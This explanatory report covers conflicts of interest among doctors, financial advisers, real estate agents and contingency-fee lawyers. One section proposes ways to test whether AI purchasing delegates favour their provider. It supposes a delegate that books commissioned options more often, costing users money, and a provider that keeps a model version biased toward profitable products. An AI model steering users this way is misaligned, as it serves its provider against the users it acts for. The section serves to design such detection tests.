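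Mothers who are doctors could still have a lower caesarean rate because they are healthier or dislike surgery. Johnson and Rehavi therefore looked at California hospitals owned by a health insurer, which bears the cost of the surgery and pays most of its doctors a salary. The caesarean rate for other mothers was almost five percentage points lower in those hospitals than elsewhere, while the rate for mothers who were doctors was about the same in both. Differences in health or preference would not easily explain why treatment varied with the hospital's finances only for the less informed patients.

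Medical knowledge seems to have mattered more than professional status. In Texas, doctors whose specialities were relevant to childbirth had a caesarean rate about four percentage points lower than mothers who were not doctors, while for other doctors the difference was only about one point. Doctors and their babies also had fewer complications, so the doctors do not seem to have been refusing operations they needed. However, families choose their insurer, and Johnson and Rehavi could not rule out that doctors and other patients chose for different reasons.

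Knowledge appears to help much less in medicine as a whole. In *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019) found that doctors, as patients, were only slightly more likely than others to receive recommended care and avoid care of little value. The study used ten years of records from the US Military Health System, according to CMAJ. The small difference may mean that doctors treat everybody about equally well or badly. It may also mean that even well-informed patients tend to defer to the doctor in charge, an explanation The Hospitalist attributed to the researchers. If patients do defer, a small gap between expert and ordinary clients does not show that the ordinary ones are safe from disloyalty.

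### Financial advisers who follow their own advice

Financial advisers often earn commissions on the investment funds they recommend. If an adviser sold clients expensive funds and kept his own savings in cheap ones, it would be hard to believe that he was acting in good faith. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) looks for this pattern in the records of two Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013, which cover almost 500,000 clients and the personal accounts of 3,276 advisers.

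The advisers bought much the same investments for themselves as for their clients. In the version published in 2021, the funds in advisers' accounts charged an average of 2.44% a year, and those in clients' accounts charged 2.35%. Advisers favored funds that had recently done well slightly more than clients did. Both groups held almost nothing in index funds, which track the market at low cost. After fees, each group earned about 3% a year less than the market would have paid for the same risk.

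Advisers and clients could have similar portfolios because advisers attract clients who already think as they do. To test this, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients whose adviser died, retired or left the industry. Before the change, about 5% of these clients' purchases coincided with a purchase by their current adviser and only 1% with one by their future adviser. After the change, the overlap with the new adviser rose more than fourfold. Advisers therefore seem to pass their own habits on to clients.

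An adviser might also buy bad funds for himself so that he can tell clients he owns them. Linnainmaa and colleagues call this "window dressing" and give four reasons to doubt it:

- Advisers who left the industry kept buying expensive, actively managed funds, although they had no clients left to persuade.
- Advisers with more of their own money at stake, relative to their clients' money, invested more like their clients. Window dressing would cost these advisers the most.
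- Advisers would have earned about 0.75% a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. The funds that an adviser bought only for himself were often worse, and a show put on for clients does not require those.
- People who became advisers had invested in much the same way before they had any clients.

Together, these findings are good evidence that most of the advisers believed their own advice. The comparison is imperfect because an adviser who buys a fund for himself also receives the commission on it, so an expensive fund costs him less than it costs a client. But this discount does not explain why advisers still favoured expensive funds after leaving the industry.

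Clients lost a lot of money all the same. The reason the comparison misses this loss is a matter of arithmetic. Let *B* be a good benchmark result, *O* what representatives get for themselves and *C* what they get for clients. Then:

*B* − *C* = (*B* − *O*) + (*O* − *C*)

The own-account comparison measures only the last term. For the Canadian advisers, *O* − *C* was close to zero, while *B* − *O* was about three percentage points a year. The comparison doesn't detect an error that the representative shares with the client, however much it costs. Linnainmaa and colleagues mention another example, a 2014 study by Cheng, Raina and Xiong, which found that managers in mortgage finance bought property for themselves during the housing boom of the mid-2000s.

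Equal treatment can also be poor service if the client and the adviser have different needs. A portfolio that suits a well-paid adviser of 40 may not suit a client who is about to retire. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) found that Canadian advisers put clients into similar portfolios regardless of the clients' age and attitude to risk.

None of this shows that commissions are harmless. An earlier version of the adviser study, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar sent trained auditors to pose as clients, and advisers encouraged them to chase past returns and buy funds with higher fees. The auditors could not tell whether the advisers believed their own advice. Canadian financial firms partly funded the research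 on advisers' own portfolios, as the published version discloses, but that alone is no reason to reject the results.

The conflict may also lie with the firm. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a firm could hire advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds. Comparing each adviser's own investments with their clients' would reveal no disloyalty, yet the firm would profit from the advisers' mistakes. The researchers doubt that this happened in their sample, because the advisers ran their own franchises and the firms checked little beyond their licences. The worry would be more serious if one company chose how every representative thinks.

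### An own-account test for AI delegates

An AI delegate has no house to sell or savings to invest, so the nearest equivalent to an agent's own deal is one the AI makes for its provider. How to test for disloyalty by comparing those deals with the ones it makes for clients has to be inferred from the human studies.

One could compare the same model's results when it bargains for its provider and when it bargains for a user. For example, a provider that buys office laptops through its own delegate could have it negotiate for a user who wants the same laptops in the same quantity. The quantities must match because a large buyer would get a better price from any negotiator. If the provider consistently paid less, something in the service would differ, perhaps the instructions, the market data or the computing time. This would resemble human agents putting more effort into their own deals, but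 it need not involve bad faith, because the user may have bought a cheaper plan with a lower level of service.

Testers could also run the comparison in a simulation, changing only the principal's name in the instructions. This would show whether the model responds to the name, but not how the provider equips the delegate it uses for its own purchases.

A more direct test would give the delegate the same request, options and prices many times, and decide at random whether its provider earns a commission on one of the options. Suppose the delegate books a particular airline in 30% of runs when the airline pays no commission and 42% when it does. If that airline's tickets cost $40 more than equally good alternatives, the commission costs users an average of $4.80 per booking (12% × $40). Because the goods and the customer are the same in both groups, the difference can't be due to better kitchens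 or impatient clients. If the delegate makes the purchase itself, the difference can't be due to users ignoring its advice either.

The test has to cover the whole product, including the software that finds and ranks the options, because a model could choose faithfully from a list that a sponsor had paid to shape. The commission also has to affect the system as it would in ordinary use. Telling the model about a commission shows how it responds to that information, but a provider could act on the same commission by changing the ranking without the model's knowledge.

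Johnson and Rehavi's results suggest also varying what users know. Only half of the simulated users would tell the delegate the going price. If a commission changed the outcome mainly for users who did not know the price, the provider would be profiting from their ignorance. An equal change for both groups would mean that knowing the price offers little protection.

AI delegates could also be tested using ordinary transactions, as with the Virginia homes. Some companies that offer delegates may also sell goods in the markets where those delegates shop. Researchers could track what users pay before and after such a company starts selling its own product, using similar products as a comparison. This would capture conflicts in real use, although prices and quality might change for other reasons when a new seller arrives.

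A delegate could pass all these tests and still serve its users badly. If it bargains poorly for everyone, the provider's results will match the users', just as the Canadian advisers' results matched their clients'. A provider could also try several versions of a model and keep the one that happened to favour profitable products. Switching off the commission would then change nothing, because the preference would already be part of the model. To detect these problems, testers would have to compare the delegate's deals with the best ones available, and compare the chosen version with those the provider rejected.

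## Do commissions make real estate agents steer clients, and did the 2024 settlement help?

In the United States, a home seller has usually paid both her own agent and the buyer's agent, who bargains against her. The seller's contract sets a total commission, typically 5% to 6% of the price, and the two agents usually split it equally. Because sellers can offer different rates, a buyer's agent may earn more from one home than from another that suits the client just as well. Steering means guiding the client towards the home on which the agent would earn more.

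Two large studies found that homes took longer to sell and were more likely to go unsold when the seller offered the buyer's agent a lower commission. A 2024 legal settlement revised the rules for these offers, but commissions have barely changed.

### How sellers came to pay the buyer's agent

The split commission dates from the early twentieth century, when brokers worried that buyers and sellers would find ways to avoid paying them. According to *Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2015), the predecessor of the National Association of Realtors adopted a code of ethics in 1913 under which members were to charge the regular local commission and share it equally with any member who found a buyer. The usual total in Boston was 2.5% in the 1920s and 5% by 1940, and 5% was still the most common rate when the paper was written.

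Trade groups also published fee schedules until antitrust lawsuits led the association to ban them in 1971. *Et Tu, Agent?* (Barry, Fried and Hatfield, 2025) reports that to advertise in nearly any Multiple Listing Service, the database that agents share, sellers still had to name a commission for the buyer's agent. An offer of $1 would have satisfied this rule, yet in most markets more than 99% of sellers offered at least 2%. Agents could see each offer in the database, but until recently buyers generally could not.

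Suppose a buyer is considering two similar homes, each priced at $400,000. One seller offers the buyer's agent 2.5% and the other offers 1.5%, so the agent's side would earn $10,000 from the first home and $6,000 from the second. If the second seller then cuts her price by $10,000, her home becomes a better deal for the buyer, but the commission on it falls by $150. An agent who thinks only of her own pay will not tell the buyer about the price cut.

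Barwick and colleagues use a simple model to explain why sellers offer such high commissions. Two sellers have identical homes, and a single buyer's agent chooses which one to show. Suppose either home would sell for $400,000 and each seller would accept $380,000 after fees. The agent won't show the home with the lower commission, so both sellers raise their offers until they have given up the whole $20,000 difference. With an equal split, the seller's agent and the buyer's agent each get $10,000 for work that costs $2,000.

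Letting sellers choose the split doesn't help in this model. They would cut their own agent's fee to $4,000, just enough to cover $2,000 of work when only half the homes sell, and offer the other $16,000 to the buyer's agent. If the buyer paid her own agent, she would pay $2,000 and the seller would pay $4,000, for a total of $6,000 instead of $20,000. The model is extreme, since no home can sell without a buyer's agent and one of the two homes always goes unsold. But it shows that fees stay high as long as sellers compete for the agents who bring buyers.

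### Homes that offer a lower commission

Barwick and colleagues tested for steering using 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. About 90% of them offered the buyer's agent either 2% or 2.5%. Overall, 65% of listings sold, but listings offering less than 2.5% were 5 percentage points less likely to sell. Those that sold took about eight days (12%) longer and went for about the same price.

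Homes with low commissions might sell slowly for other reasons, such as being worse houses. But the gap was similar between listings of the same home with different commissions. This comparison can still mislead, because an owner who fails to sell at 2% may relist at 2.5%, and the first failure then counts against the low commission even if something else caused it.

They also estimated the gap using only the differences in commission that came from the location of the listing agent's office. Offices near a branch of Coldwell Banker, an expensive chain, tended to offer higher commissions, and those near a branch of Century 21, a cheaper one, tended to offer lower ones. This gave a gap of 8 percentage points. The method works only if location does not affect sales in some other way, but it makes the relisting problem less worrying.

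Seller patience is another possible explanation. An owner in no hurry might pay a low commission, ask a high price and not mind if the home doesn't sell. Barwick and colleagues measured patience by comparing each asking price with the price predicted from the home's features. Among equally patient sellers, the gap between low- and high-commission listings remained. When the same seller had listings at different commission rates, the low-commission ones were 7 percentage points less likely to sell.

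The seller's own agent might also work less hard for a smaller fee. To check this, the researchers compared homes of the same type that one agent listed in the same year and that would pay her almost the same amount. For example, a 2% commission on a $500,000 home and a 2.5% commission on a $400,000 home both come to $10,000, so she has the same reason to work on each. But a buyer's agent looking for a $500,000 home would find the 2% offer unattractive. Low-commission homes still sold less often. The researchers could not see the listing agents' pay, so they assumed it equaled the buyer's agents' pay, as it did in 90% of a sample of 70 settlement statements.

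The pattern across neighbourhoods and firms also fits steering. Low-commission homes did worse when more of their neighbours offered high commissions. They also did worse when listed by a new independent brokerage, which depends heavily on other agents' cooperation. The largest firms bought disproportionately few low-commission homes for their clients.

The Massachusetts data end in 2011, before property websites were as large as they are now. Industry groups argue that buyers can now find homes themselves, that agents depend on referrals, and that agents' duty of loyalty forbids steering. Barry and colleagues tested this argument with 264,139 listings on the property website Redfin in 34 large markets between June 2021 and February 2022. They identified the going commission rate in each market and compared homes at or above that rate with homes below it, adjusting for price, location, size,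 age and the listing agent.

| Commission offered to the buyer's agent | Extra time to sell | Fall in the odds of selling within 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Below the going rate, usually at least 2.5% | 15.5% | 22% |
| Below the going rate, usually 2% to 2.5% | 16.9% | 33% |
| Below 2% | 32.7% | 51% |

The study also measured buyers' attention by page views on Redfin. If agents leave low-commission homes out of the listings they send to clients, fewer people should open those homes' pages. Texas McCombs' *Lowering Commissions Can Slow Home Sales*, a summary from Hatfield's university, reports that homes with the lowest commissions got 8% fewer views and those with mid-range commissions got 4% fewer.

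The same summary says that homes with the lowest commissions were 51% less likely to sell, but the 51% is a drop in the odds of selling, not in the probability. A home with a 90% chance of selling has odds of nine to one. Cutting those odds by 51% lowers the chance to about 82%, so the risk of not selling still rises substantially, from 10% to about 18%. Barry and colleagues estimate that this risk rises by 75% in a typical market.

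These national results are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Massachusetts ones because they do not compare the same home at different commissions. Only about 1% of sellers offered less than 2%, and they may differ from other sellers in ways the data do not record. The study also left out homes that found a buyer within eight days. REX, a brokerage that challenged Oregon's ban on commission rebates in court, paid for the data collection, and Fried used to work there. However, the data and code are public, and the two studies found effects in the same direction using different methods.

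Neither study observed what agents told their clients, so the case for steering depends on ruling out other explanations. Barry and colleagues also cite recorded phone calls in which agents refused to show low-commission homes. The evidence that steering happens is good, but it doesn't show how many agents do it or how often a buyer misses a home she would have preferred.

Fear of steering may cost more than steering itself. The owner of a $400,000 home saves $2,000 by offering a 2% commission instead of 2.5%, and may well decide that the saving isn't worth the risk of not selling. Low-commission brokerages then struggle to grow. In Massachusetts, new firms that specialised in low commissions were less likely than similar firms with higher commissions to reach the top quarter of their market by revenue.

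### When one agent acts for both sides

The half of the commission that normally goes to the buyer's agent also creates a conflict for the seller's agent. In dual agency, one agent or firm acts for both sides and may keep both halves.

Suppose the total commission is 5% and the seller has an offer of $400,000 from a buyer her own agent also represents and one of $410,000 from a buyer with a separate agent. The seller's agent would earn $20,000 from the first and $10,250 from the second, before the agent's firm takes its share. The seller would net $9,500 less from the first. The outside buyer would have to offer more than $800,000 for the seller's agent to earn more by recommending that offer.

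A contract can reduce the commission when there is no second agent to pay, but a modest discount does not remove the conflict. At a total commission of 4%, the agent would still earn $16,000 by selling to her own buyer. When two agents at the same firm represent the buyer and the seller, each earns only half the commission, but the firm still has a reason to favour its own buyers.

We can't infer from the strength of this incentive how much sellers lose. Levitt and Syverson's Chicago study offers a hint, since agents seemed to bargain harder with unrepresented buyers when selling their own homes than when selling a client's. This is not a direct test of dual agency, because an unrepresented buyer is not necessarily a client of the seller's agent.

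In May 2026, the property website Zillow estimated the loss at about $2,165 per seller, or roughly half a percent of the price of a $400,000 home. Zillow has a commercial stake in the dispute over how agents share listings, and outside readers doubted the size of its figures.

That dispute matters here because a firm that keeps a listing to itself for a while is more likely to find the buyer too. The National Association of Realtors had required members to enter a home in the shared database within a day of marketing it. The association has since relaxed this policy, according to *Commissions and Omissions*, a Federal Reserve note by Banerjee and Paciorek (2025).

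### What the settlement changed

Home sellers in Missouri sued the association and several large brokerages in 2019, claiming that the commission rules forced them to pay inflated fees. In 2023 a jury awarded the sellers $1.8 billion. In March 2024 the association agreed to pay $418 million and change its rules, and the changes took effect that August:

- Sellers' agents can no longer advertise a commission for the buyer's agent in the shared database.
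- Sellers no longer have to offer the buyer's agent anything.
- Buyers must sign a written agreement that states their agent's pay before the agent shows them homes. The agent may not collect more than that from any source.

Banerjee and Paciorek studied about 45 million listings from 1995 to 2023, before the settlement. The average commission offered to buyers' agents fell from about 3% in the late 1990s to about 2.7%. Rising house prices could explain more than half of the fall, since an agent can still earn more from a smaller percentage of a more expensive home.

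The note also examines 15 states that already required written agreements with buyers. These laws were associated with a fall in commissions of only 0.03 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, a fall of more than about 0.12 points (roughly $500 on a $400,000 home) is unlikely. But ten of the 15 states adopted their rules in the 1990s, before the data began or while they were still sparse. Some of the agreements also imposed few requirements. For example, Oklahoma's standard form let the agent tick a box to accept whatever the seller's side offered, which the settlement does not allow.

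Early evidence since the settlement is similar. In *The Economic Effects of the 2024 NAR Settlement*, Duarte and Zhang (2025) combined a survey of agents with listing data. As Burdick (2025) reported in the trade press, they found that commissions had not fallen, more buyers were going without an agent, and business had shifted towards experienced agents. They considered the overall effect on welfare ambiguous. A buyer without an agent may save a fee but has to bargain alone against the seller's agent.

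Commissions may have risen since the settlement. *After a year of NAR's new rules, commissions are … up?* (Real Estate News, 2025) reports that after a year under the new rules, the average rate for buyers' agents was up slightly and sellers were still paying it in most cases.

In April 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, and the National Urban League published a report that found no significant fall in commissions (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). It was based on a mid-2025 survey of 223 housing counsellors in 37 states (Real Estate News, 2026). *Down payments and private listings, not commissions, remain buyers’ biggest hurdles* (JBizNews) describes what appears to be the same survey, in which only 7% of counsellors said that their first-time buyers were paying lower commissions than a year earlier. These are counsellors' impressions rather than records of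 fees, but Redfin's data also showed little change.

### Why commissions moved so little

The old rule never required sellers to offer 2% or 3%, so removing it did not remove their reason for offering that much. This was already evident in Seattle, where the listing service, which is independent of the national association, stopped requiring an offer to buyers' agents in October 2019. In data Barry and colleagues collected about two years later, more than 95% of Seattle sellers still offered at least the going rate, and fewer than one in a thousand offered less than 1%.

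Agents can still find out commissions that have been taken out of the database, because sellers' agents can post them on their own websites or give them over the phone. The association's president predicted that members would "figure out how to efficiently communicate the information". Barry and colleagues fear that the change has mainly made steering harder to study, since researchers can no longer collect the rates from one place.

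The written agreements could have made more difference, because buyers agree on the agent's fee before they start looking. But an agreement that guarantees the agent 1% and lets her collect up to 3% from the seller leaves her almost as much reason to steer as before. Barry and colleagues think such a range may comply with the settlement. They also cite a review by the law professor Tanya Monestier, who found agreements that let agents raise their fee later or collect bonuses from sellers.

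Many buyers do not negotiate their agent's fee, and those who expect the seller to pay it have little reason to. Two-thirds of the housing counsellors said that their clients never, rarely or only sometimes negotiated the fee. In 2025, mystery shoppers sent by the Consumer Policy Center interviewed 281 buyers' agents in 26 metropolitan areas and found that agents resisted negotiation, according to HousingWire.

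Barry and colleagues would go further and bar buyers' agents from accepting any pay that the seller sets. The industry objects that many buyers can barely afford a down payment and could not also pay an agent in cash. But the fee could come out of the sale price. A buyer who values a home at $400,000 and owes her agent $6,000 could offer $406,000 on condition that the seller pays the agent from the proceeds. The seller would receive the same $400,000 before her own agent's fee, but the buyer would have negotiated the $6,000 herself. REX used this method and, according to its chief executive, had no trouble with appraisals or lenders.

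How far fees would fall is uncertain, because nobody has observed a full separation in the American market. In *Full ‘Decoupling’ Would Cut Commissions in Half* (Sin, 2025), the economist Gi Heung Kim says the size of the effect in his own model surprised him. Banerjee and Paciorek summarise the result as commissions falling by at least half, with some of the savings reaching buyers through lower house prices.

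Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2024), in *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare*, expect lower commissions to raise house prices instead. Buyers will probably sell their homes one day, so they will pay more now if selling later costs less. In their model, most of the gain goes to existing homeowners, and the higher prices may shut out some buyers who are short of cash.

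## Do lawyers on contingency fees settle too early or too cheaply?

A lawyer on a contingency fee keeps a share of whatever the client recovers and earns nothing if the client loses. In the United States the share is usually between 33% and 40%, according to Stanford Law School's *Are Contingency Fees Competitive?*, and virtually every personal injury lawyer charges this way. This gives the lawyer a much stronger incentive to fight for each extra dollar than a seller's real estate agent has, since the agent keeps only about 1.5 cents of it. But going to trial takes a great deal of the lawyer's time, which the client doesn't pay for directly.

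Lawyers on contingency fees seem to finish cases sooner than lawyers who bill by the hour, and they put less time into small cases. It is much less certain that their clients end up with less money.

Contingency fees exist because many injured people cannot afford to pay a lawyer by the hour. The lawyer in effect lends the client her time and writes off the loan if they lose. *Contingency Fee Conflicts* (Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato, 2024) recounts that English courts banned such fees, partly because they feared excessive lawsuits. American states gradually accepted them, and Maine was the last to do so, in 1965. Clients who could pay by the hour rarely get the choice. A 1991 Federal Trade Commission report found that 97% of lawyers took injury cases only on a contingency fee.

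### Why a lawyer may prefer a low settlement

Suppose a defendant offers $60,000 to settle an injury claim. The expected verdict, averaged over all possible trial outcomes, is $100,000. A trial would cost the lawyer $20,000, mostly in time, and her fee is one-third whether the claim settles or goes to trial.

| | Settle for $60,000 | Go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Client receives | $40,000 | $66,667 |
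| Lawyer receives, after her trial costs | $20,000 | $13,333 |
| Both together | $60,000 | $80,000 |

Settling leaves the lawyer better off but loses the client $26,667. In general, the lawyer gains from any settlement above *J* − *c*/*f*, where *J* is the expected verdict, *c* is her cost of trial and *f* is her share. Here that threshold is $40,000. Each extra dollar of trial costs lowers the minimum offer she would accept by three dollars, because she bears the whole cost but gets only a third of the verdict.

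A client who cares only about the average result would refuse any offer below $100,000, even though the client and lawyer together would do better to accept anything above $80,000. If the defendant offered $90,000, a trial would bring the client $6,667 more than settling but leave the lawyer $16,667 worse off. The lawyer's self-interest is wasteful only for offers between $40,000 and $80,000, which she would accept although a trial would leave the two of them better off together.

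Economists have studied this conflict since at least 1970, when Schwartz and Mitchell published an analysis of contingency fees in injury cases. Miller's *Some Agency Problems in Settlement* (1987) worked out the different minimums that lawyer and client would accept. Calandrillo and colleagues, who credit Miller, add the defendant to the analysis. In their example, the client has a 60% chance of winning $100,000 and a trial costs the lawyer $15,000, so the lawyer would accept any settlement above $15,000 while the client should hold out for $60,000. The defendant thinks the client's chance is only 40% and would spend $20,000 on a trial, so the defendant would pay at most $60,000. Almost any settlement the two sides could reach would therefore be bad for the client.

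These examples leave out the client's dislike of risk. Someone with medical bills may sensibly prefer a guaranteed $40,000 to a gamble that pays $66,667 on average. The lawyer's risk is spread across many cases, so in this respect she may be more willing than her client to go to trial.

### When the lawyer may hold out too long

The usual argument assumes that the lawyer would do a fixed amount of work at trial. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2002), in *A Note on Settlements under the Contingent Fee Method of Compensating Lawyers*, point out that she also chooses how much to prepare. She bears the full cost of each hour but keeps only a fraction of what it adds to the award, so she prepares less than a well-informed client paying by the hour would want. This makes going to trial, and therefore turning down a settlement, less expensive for her.

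In one example, a claim pays $15,000 if the plaintiff wins, and the lawyer's time costs $100 an hour. The plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning if the lawyer puts 10 hours of work into the trial, and a 90% chance if the lawyer puts in 90. The defendant's trial costs are either $3,000 (60% probability) or $15,000 (40%), and only the defendant knows which. The plaintiff's side names a settlement figure, and the defendant accepts it or goes to trial.

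A client who understood the case and paid by the hour would want 90 hours of work, which would cost $9,000 and bring an expected $13,500. A trial would then cost the defendant either $16,500 or $28,500, including defence costs. The defendant would always accept a demand for $16,500 but would accept one for $28,500 only 40% of the time. The higher demand would bring the client $14,100 on average, so he asks for $16,500 and the case settles.

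Suppose a lawyer with a 25% contingency fee decides instead. Ninety hours of work would earn her $3,375 but cost her $9,000, so she would work only 10 hours, earning $1,125 for $1,000 of her time. The defendant would therefore pay less to settle, at most $7,500 or $19,500. A demand for $7,500 would certainly succeed and earn her $1,875. A demand for $19,500 would earn her $4,875 if it succeeded and $125 after the cost of her time if the case went to trial, for an average of $2,025. She therefore demands $19,500, and the case goes to trial 60% of the time.

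Polinsky and Rubinfeld show that if trials were cheap but nothing else changed, the lawyer would still demand less than the client would. This result also requires high defence costs to be rarer than low ones. A defendant who expects a poorly prepared opponent settles only if his own costs are high. If few defendants have costs around that level, the lawyer can raise her demand without losing many settlements.

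The client loses here because the lawyer's weak threat of trial takes $9,000 off what either kind of defendant would pay. Her high demand doesn't hurt him. If she will work only 10 hours, the client also does better when she asks for $19,500 than when she takes a sure $7,500, because he gets $7,875 on average instead of $5,625. The share of cases a lawyer settles is therefore a poor guide to how well she serves her clients.

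### How the fee changes the opponent's offer

A defendant who knows how the plaintiff pays his lawyer can adjust the settlement offer accordingly. Bebchuk and Guzman (1996), in *How Would You Like to Pay for That?*, argue that this can make a contingency fee valuable to the client. They consider a claim with an expected verdict of $1,000. The lawyer spends $50 of time before the negotiations and would spend another $250 at trial. A client who pays by the hour would gain only $750 by going to trial, so the defendant offers $750. A client on a contingency fee pays nothing extra for a trial and will refuse anything below $1,000, so the defendant offers $1,000.

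In a competitive market, the lawyer would charge a 5% fee, which gives her the same $50 as the hourly contract. The client would keep $950 instead of $700.

The advantage disappears if the lawyer decides whether to settle. A trial would cost her $250 in time and add nothing to her fee, so she would be glad to settle for much less than $1,000. She would even pay the client to settle. Bebchuk and Guzman assume that lawyers protect their reputations by refusing to make such payments. They also accept that when the lawyer runs the case, this bargaining effect is less likely to outweigh the ordinary conflict of interest.

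Whether the lawyer takes a higher percentage at trial also matters. Bebchuk and Guzman cite a range of 25% to 33% for cases that settle before trial and 33% to 40% for cases that don't. In the $60,000 example, a lawyer who took 40% of a verdict would make $20,000 from a trial after costs, the same as she would make by settling, so she would have no reason to push the client to accept the offer. But the client would keep only $60,000 of the expected verdict. He would therefore accept a settlement of $90,000 instead of holding out for $100,000, and a well-informed defendant could offer $10,000 less.

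Leshem argues in *Contingent Fees, Signaling and Settlement Authority* (2009) that clients may do better to let the lawyer make the settlement decisions. In this model, the client knows how strong the claim is and the defendant does not, so the defendant discourages exaggeration by rejecting high demands more often. A contingency lawyer has more to lose from a trial than her client, so a smaller risk of rejection is enough to deter her from exaggerating, and the defendant accepts her demands more often.

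Schelling saw the same kind of benefit in a representative whose interests differ from the client's. However, the model assumes that the client can monitor the lawyer's effort and that the plaintiff's side makes the only demand. If the defendant makes the offer instead, the lawyer's reluctance to go to trial gives the defendant a reason to offer less.

### Hours worked and demands made

Theorists disagree about whether contingency lawyers work too little. Danzon (1983), in *Contingent fees for personal injury litigation*, concluded that if neither lawyer nor client minds risk, the fee leads the lawyer to do as much work as a fully informed client would buy by the hour. A client who dislikes risk benefits further because the lawyer bears some of the risk.

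The earliest data, from Rosenthal's 1974 study of sixty injury cases in New York, seem to support the view that contingency lawyers underinvest in their cases, according to Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues (1985) in *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort*. They describe a lawyer who can settle for $6,000 after 20 hours, or double the recovery by working another 40 hours and going to trial. On a one-third fee, settling earns her $100 an hour, but the extra work earns only $50 an hour. If she has other cases waiting, she will probably settle.

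Kritzer and colleagues compared 267 lawyers on contingency fees with 371 who billed by the hour, in cases drawn at random from twelve state and federal courts. They interviewed the lawyers roughly two years after each case closed. They estimated how much time lawyers in each group would have spent on the same case, adjusting for 30 factors such as the amount at stake, the complexity of the case and the number of documents the other side filed.

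Contingency lawyers worked an estimated 46 hours on an average case, and hourly lawyers worked 50. The difference was statistically significant only in cases with $6,000 or less at stake. In a $6,000 case, contingency lawyers worked about seven hours less than hourly lawyers, or 22%. In bigger cases they worked at least as long. But most state lawsuits were small, with a median of about $4,500 at stake in 1978.

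The seven hours are weak evidence that clients lost anything. Hourly lawyers have a reason to work too long, so they may be the ones who worked the wrong number of hours. Most of them also represented defendants, whose cases may need a different amount of work. Kritzer and colleagues looked at results separately and found no relationship between a contingency lawyer's hours and how well the case turned out.

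The fee had a clearer effect on what lawyers asked for. *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation* (Kritzer, 1987) used interviews from the same project and found that 77% of contingency lawyers bargained only over money, compared with 51% of hourly lawyers. Just 3% of contingency lawyers made only non-monetary demands, compared with 19% of hourly lawyers.

Contingency lawyers turn away cases that will not produce money, which explains some of the gap. The gap narrowed to 78% against 63% in cases where the lawyer could put a dollar value on the stakes. Kritzer gives the example of a woman who buys a used car that keeps breaking down and loses her job as a result. The best deal for her might be another car from the dealer's lot with an extended warranty, but that deal would produce no money from which her lawyer could take a one-third fee.

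### Delay and abandoned claims

Polinsky and Rubinfeld count Thomason's 1991 article on workers' compensation among the works that find contingency lawyers too willing to accept low settlements. Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, compared states in 1992 and also compared medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after a law limited contingency fees. They found that hourly fees led to more low-quality lawsuits and slower settlements.

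So contingency lawyers appear to settle faster, as the theory predicts. But hourly lawyers may have been dragging cases out, in which case the faster settlements were good for clients. The speed of a settlement also doesn't show whether the client got a fair amount.

A contingency fee can also reward delay. Suppose a lawyer takes a quarter of the disability benefits that build up while a claim is pending. If the benefit is $1,600 a month, each month of delay adds $400 to her fee.

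Watanabe (2007), in *Estimating the Degree of Expert's Agency Problem*, tried to measure how far lawyers serve themselves, using data on malpractice disputes in Florida from 1985 to 1999, including when the plaintiff's side settled, sued or gave up. In the paper's bargaining model, a self-interested lawyer drops claims sooner and more often because she pays to pursue them. The estimate was 0.81 on a scale from 0 (the lawyer considers only what the client recovers) to 1 (she considers only her own profit).

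A lawyer who scored 0 would ignore the cost of her own time completely, so nobody should expect a score that low. Watanabe's more useful estimate is that lawyers and clients together ended up 15% worse off than if the lawyer had weighed the whole payment against the whole cost. This is the most direct evidence that contingency fees distort lawyers' decisions, but it comes from a draft and depends heavily on the model. For example, if lawyers recognised hopeless claims faster than the model allows, their early exits would look more selfish than they were.

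Watanabe's result conflicts with that of Kritzer and colleagues, who found little sign of a problem except in small cases, but both may be right. Kritzer and colleagues left out cases with more than $250,000 at stake or more than 500 hours of work, and those cases could include many serious malpractice claims. They also measured how long lawyers worked, not whether they gave up at the right time.

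### Facing the same opponents again

Most injured people sue once, while their lawyers may face the same insurance companies for years. In *Negotiation, Settlement and the Contingent Fee* (1998), Mnookin argues that existing fee arrangements favour the insurer because it can spread its risk over many cases and its lawyers, who bill by the hour, are in no hurry. A plaintiff's lawyer who takes one-third of a $100,000 settlement earns about $1,333 an hour if she settles after 25 hours of work, but only $222 an hour after 150.

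Experienced opponents take advantage of this. Kritzer interviewed corporate lawyers and their clients in Toronto, and several said the opposing lawyer's interests were important. A partner in a large firm said that satisfying the other lawyer about his fee brings a case much closer to settlement.

Regular dealings with the same insurer can make the conflict worse. A lawyer with forty claims against one insurer may not want to spoil the relationship over one of them. She could also trade one client's interests against another's. If the insurer offers $200,000 for two claims together, a one-third fee gives her $66,667 however the clients divide the money, so she has no financial reason to make sure each gets a fair share.

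They can also help the client by letting lawyers build the reputation for openness that Gilson and Mnookin describe. A lawyer whom insurers know to be willing and able to try a case should also get better offers. Mnookin expected both insurers and contingency lawyers to welcome mediation, since both save money when a case ends early. The client benefits too, as long as the settlement is no smaller.

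Which effect is stronger probably depends on whose opinion the lawyer values. Calandrillo and colleagues doubt that reputation protects clients, because most clients sue only once and cannot judge the quality of their lawyer's work. An insurer, by contrast, can compare dozens of a lawyer's settlements and learn how low an offer she will accept.

### The client's right to decide

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle, so the lawyer in the first example has to persuade her client to accept the $60,000. Leshem notes that clients can hand over this power in the fee agreement or through instructions that imply it.

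Lawyers seem to persuade their clients easily. Watanabe cites a survey by Sloan and co-authors of malpractice claimants in Florida, in which clients settled in every case where the lawyer recommended it and in only 4.8% of cases where the lawyer advised against it. The advice may have been good, but a client who always follows it is no safer than if the lawyer made the decision.

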